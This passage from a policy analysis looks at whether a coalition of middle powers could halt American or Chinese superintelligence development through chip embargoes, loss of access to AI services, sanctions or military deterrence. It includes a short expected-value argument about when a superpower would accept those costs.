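The United States could also stop much of the coalition's chip industry. Under the foreign direct product rule, it could forbid ASML or Tokyo Electron to sell some of their machines to TSMC or Samsung. Taiwanese and Korean factories also use a lot of American equipment, and ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. If both sides carried out their threats, hardly anyone could expand production of advanced chips. A coalition that wanted to halt AI could tolerate that result better than most coalitions, but its members would still lose a large part of their exports, because American companies are the main customers for their chips and memory.

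Washington can also apply pressure outside the chip industry. Brookings expects that if middle powers made even a modest joint effort to build their own AI, the United States would threaten license conditions on advanced chips, tighter rules in cloud contracts, tariffs justified by national security, and pressure through military alliances. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to the draft, members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department knows whether it sent the letter, and the immediate target was probably a new Chinese-led organization. A treaty to embargo the United States would conflict with American expectations more plainly than the joint effort Brookings describes.

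In June 2026, Washington showed how quickly it could cut foreigners off from American AI. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, though it considered the bypass minor. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it turned off both models for all customers. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

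The ban lasted 18 days. Mythos 5 first returned to about 100 American organizations, and the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked closely with the company to approve Fable 5.

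The order was a response to a security worry rather than a punishment for any country, and it hurt American customers as much as foreign ones. If companies can separate users by nationality, Washington could issue a similar order next time with much less harm to Americans. A threat to cut off the coalition's access to American AI services would be weak, because its members would already have agreed to restrict those services. But their hospitals, banks and software companies would then have to manage without them, which many governments would find hard to defend at home. Even efforts to become independent of American AI can depend on American suppliers. Japan's Noetra project, which aims to build Japanese models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

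The events of 2025 suggest that most middle powers would give in to pressure. When the United States announced tariffs on most of the world, nearly every country sought an exemption and China was almost alone in retaliating, as Buehrer and Forman (2026) note in *Economic Power, Industrial Readiness, and Deterrence*. In a CNAS war game on tariffs, described in *Game Over* (2025), players prioritized a quick deal with Washington over finding other markets, and the European and North American teams played down security disputes to keep the trade talks going. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) finds that promises made to avoid American tariffs and export controls, including promises to buy American chips, already shape European AI policy. Europe, Japan and South Korea could have retaliated by restricting ASML's machines and the world's best memory, but chose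 not to.

Allies' reliance on American military protection is probably a bigger obstacle than trade. Belfield considered what American allies could do if Washington built advanced AI without them. They could withhold their chip technology and start a rival project, using Dutch machines, Asian factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Nordic power. He thought this might give them some leverage, but that it would collapse if Washington threatened to stop defending Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because Europe could hardly replace that protection. Taiwan would have the most to lose, because the coalition would be asking it to embargo the country that sells it weapons to defend itself against China.

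The first version of the proposal did not address the risk that Washington could press members one at a time until somebody left, despite the promise of joint action. When a critic pointed this out, one of the proposers called it a good point and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. He thought the coalition would hold only if its leaders truly believed that superintelligence could kill their people or leave their countries under a superpower's permanent control, because leaders who believed that would not leave in exchange for lower tariffs.

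Few middle-power governments seem close to that view. Brookings argues that they should not use their supply positions to apply pressure at all, since this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that they pool their resources and build frontier models themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites the analyst Leicht's criticism that domestic regulation in these countries never did much to constrain frontier developers and has now become counterproductive. Leicht was writing about regulation, which is a much milder form of pressure than an embargo on EUV machines, but governments that won't risk regulation will hardly risk an embargo.

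### When a superpower expects to win

The proposers admit that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close and would give it a decisive advantage. Its leaders might then accept enormous losses for a few years in the hope of total victory. In simplified form, they would carry on if

p × V > C

where p is the chance that carrying on brings victory, V is what victory is worth to them, and C is what the coalition's penalties cost. Suppose that isolation costs the United States a tenth of its roughly $30 trillion annual output for five years, or about $15 trillion. If its leaders value a decisive advantage at $500 trillion, they would accept that cost for any chance of victory above 3%. Sanctions raise C, which hardly matters when V is so large.

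Denying chips instead affects p, by slowing the project and giving rivals time to respond. It is therefore more useful than sanctions in the last stage of a race, if the race lasts long enough. If superintelligence were two years away, the chips already in American data centers might be enough to build it. If it were five years away, a country that could not expand its stock might fail, or new Intel and Micron factories might by then be supplying the chips it needed. The critic who raised the objection used the same range of two to five years.

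Fear of the technology could also reduce V. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would see no value in winning the race to build one, and would need little pressure to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think competition could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. The coalition might reassure such officials by applying the same embargo to their rival, China, but it could not guarantee that this would stop China from continuing with its own chips.

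The proposers want to start early, before AI systems do most AI research and while diplomatic and economic pressure might still be enough. If that fails, they expect extreme economic measures to slow the superpowers' programs and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. One proposer thinks the deterrent has a good chance of working. The agreement would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defense against it. The United States and China would reject that claim, and either could veto any UN Security Council resolution supporting it.

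A military threat from this coalition would resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect between superpowers, but the coalition's forces would be much weaker. Some middle powers have skilled hackers, and Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons. None of them could strike data centers in Virginia without inviting devastating retaliation, and most of the countries that make the chips rely on American forces for their defense.
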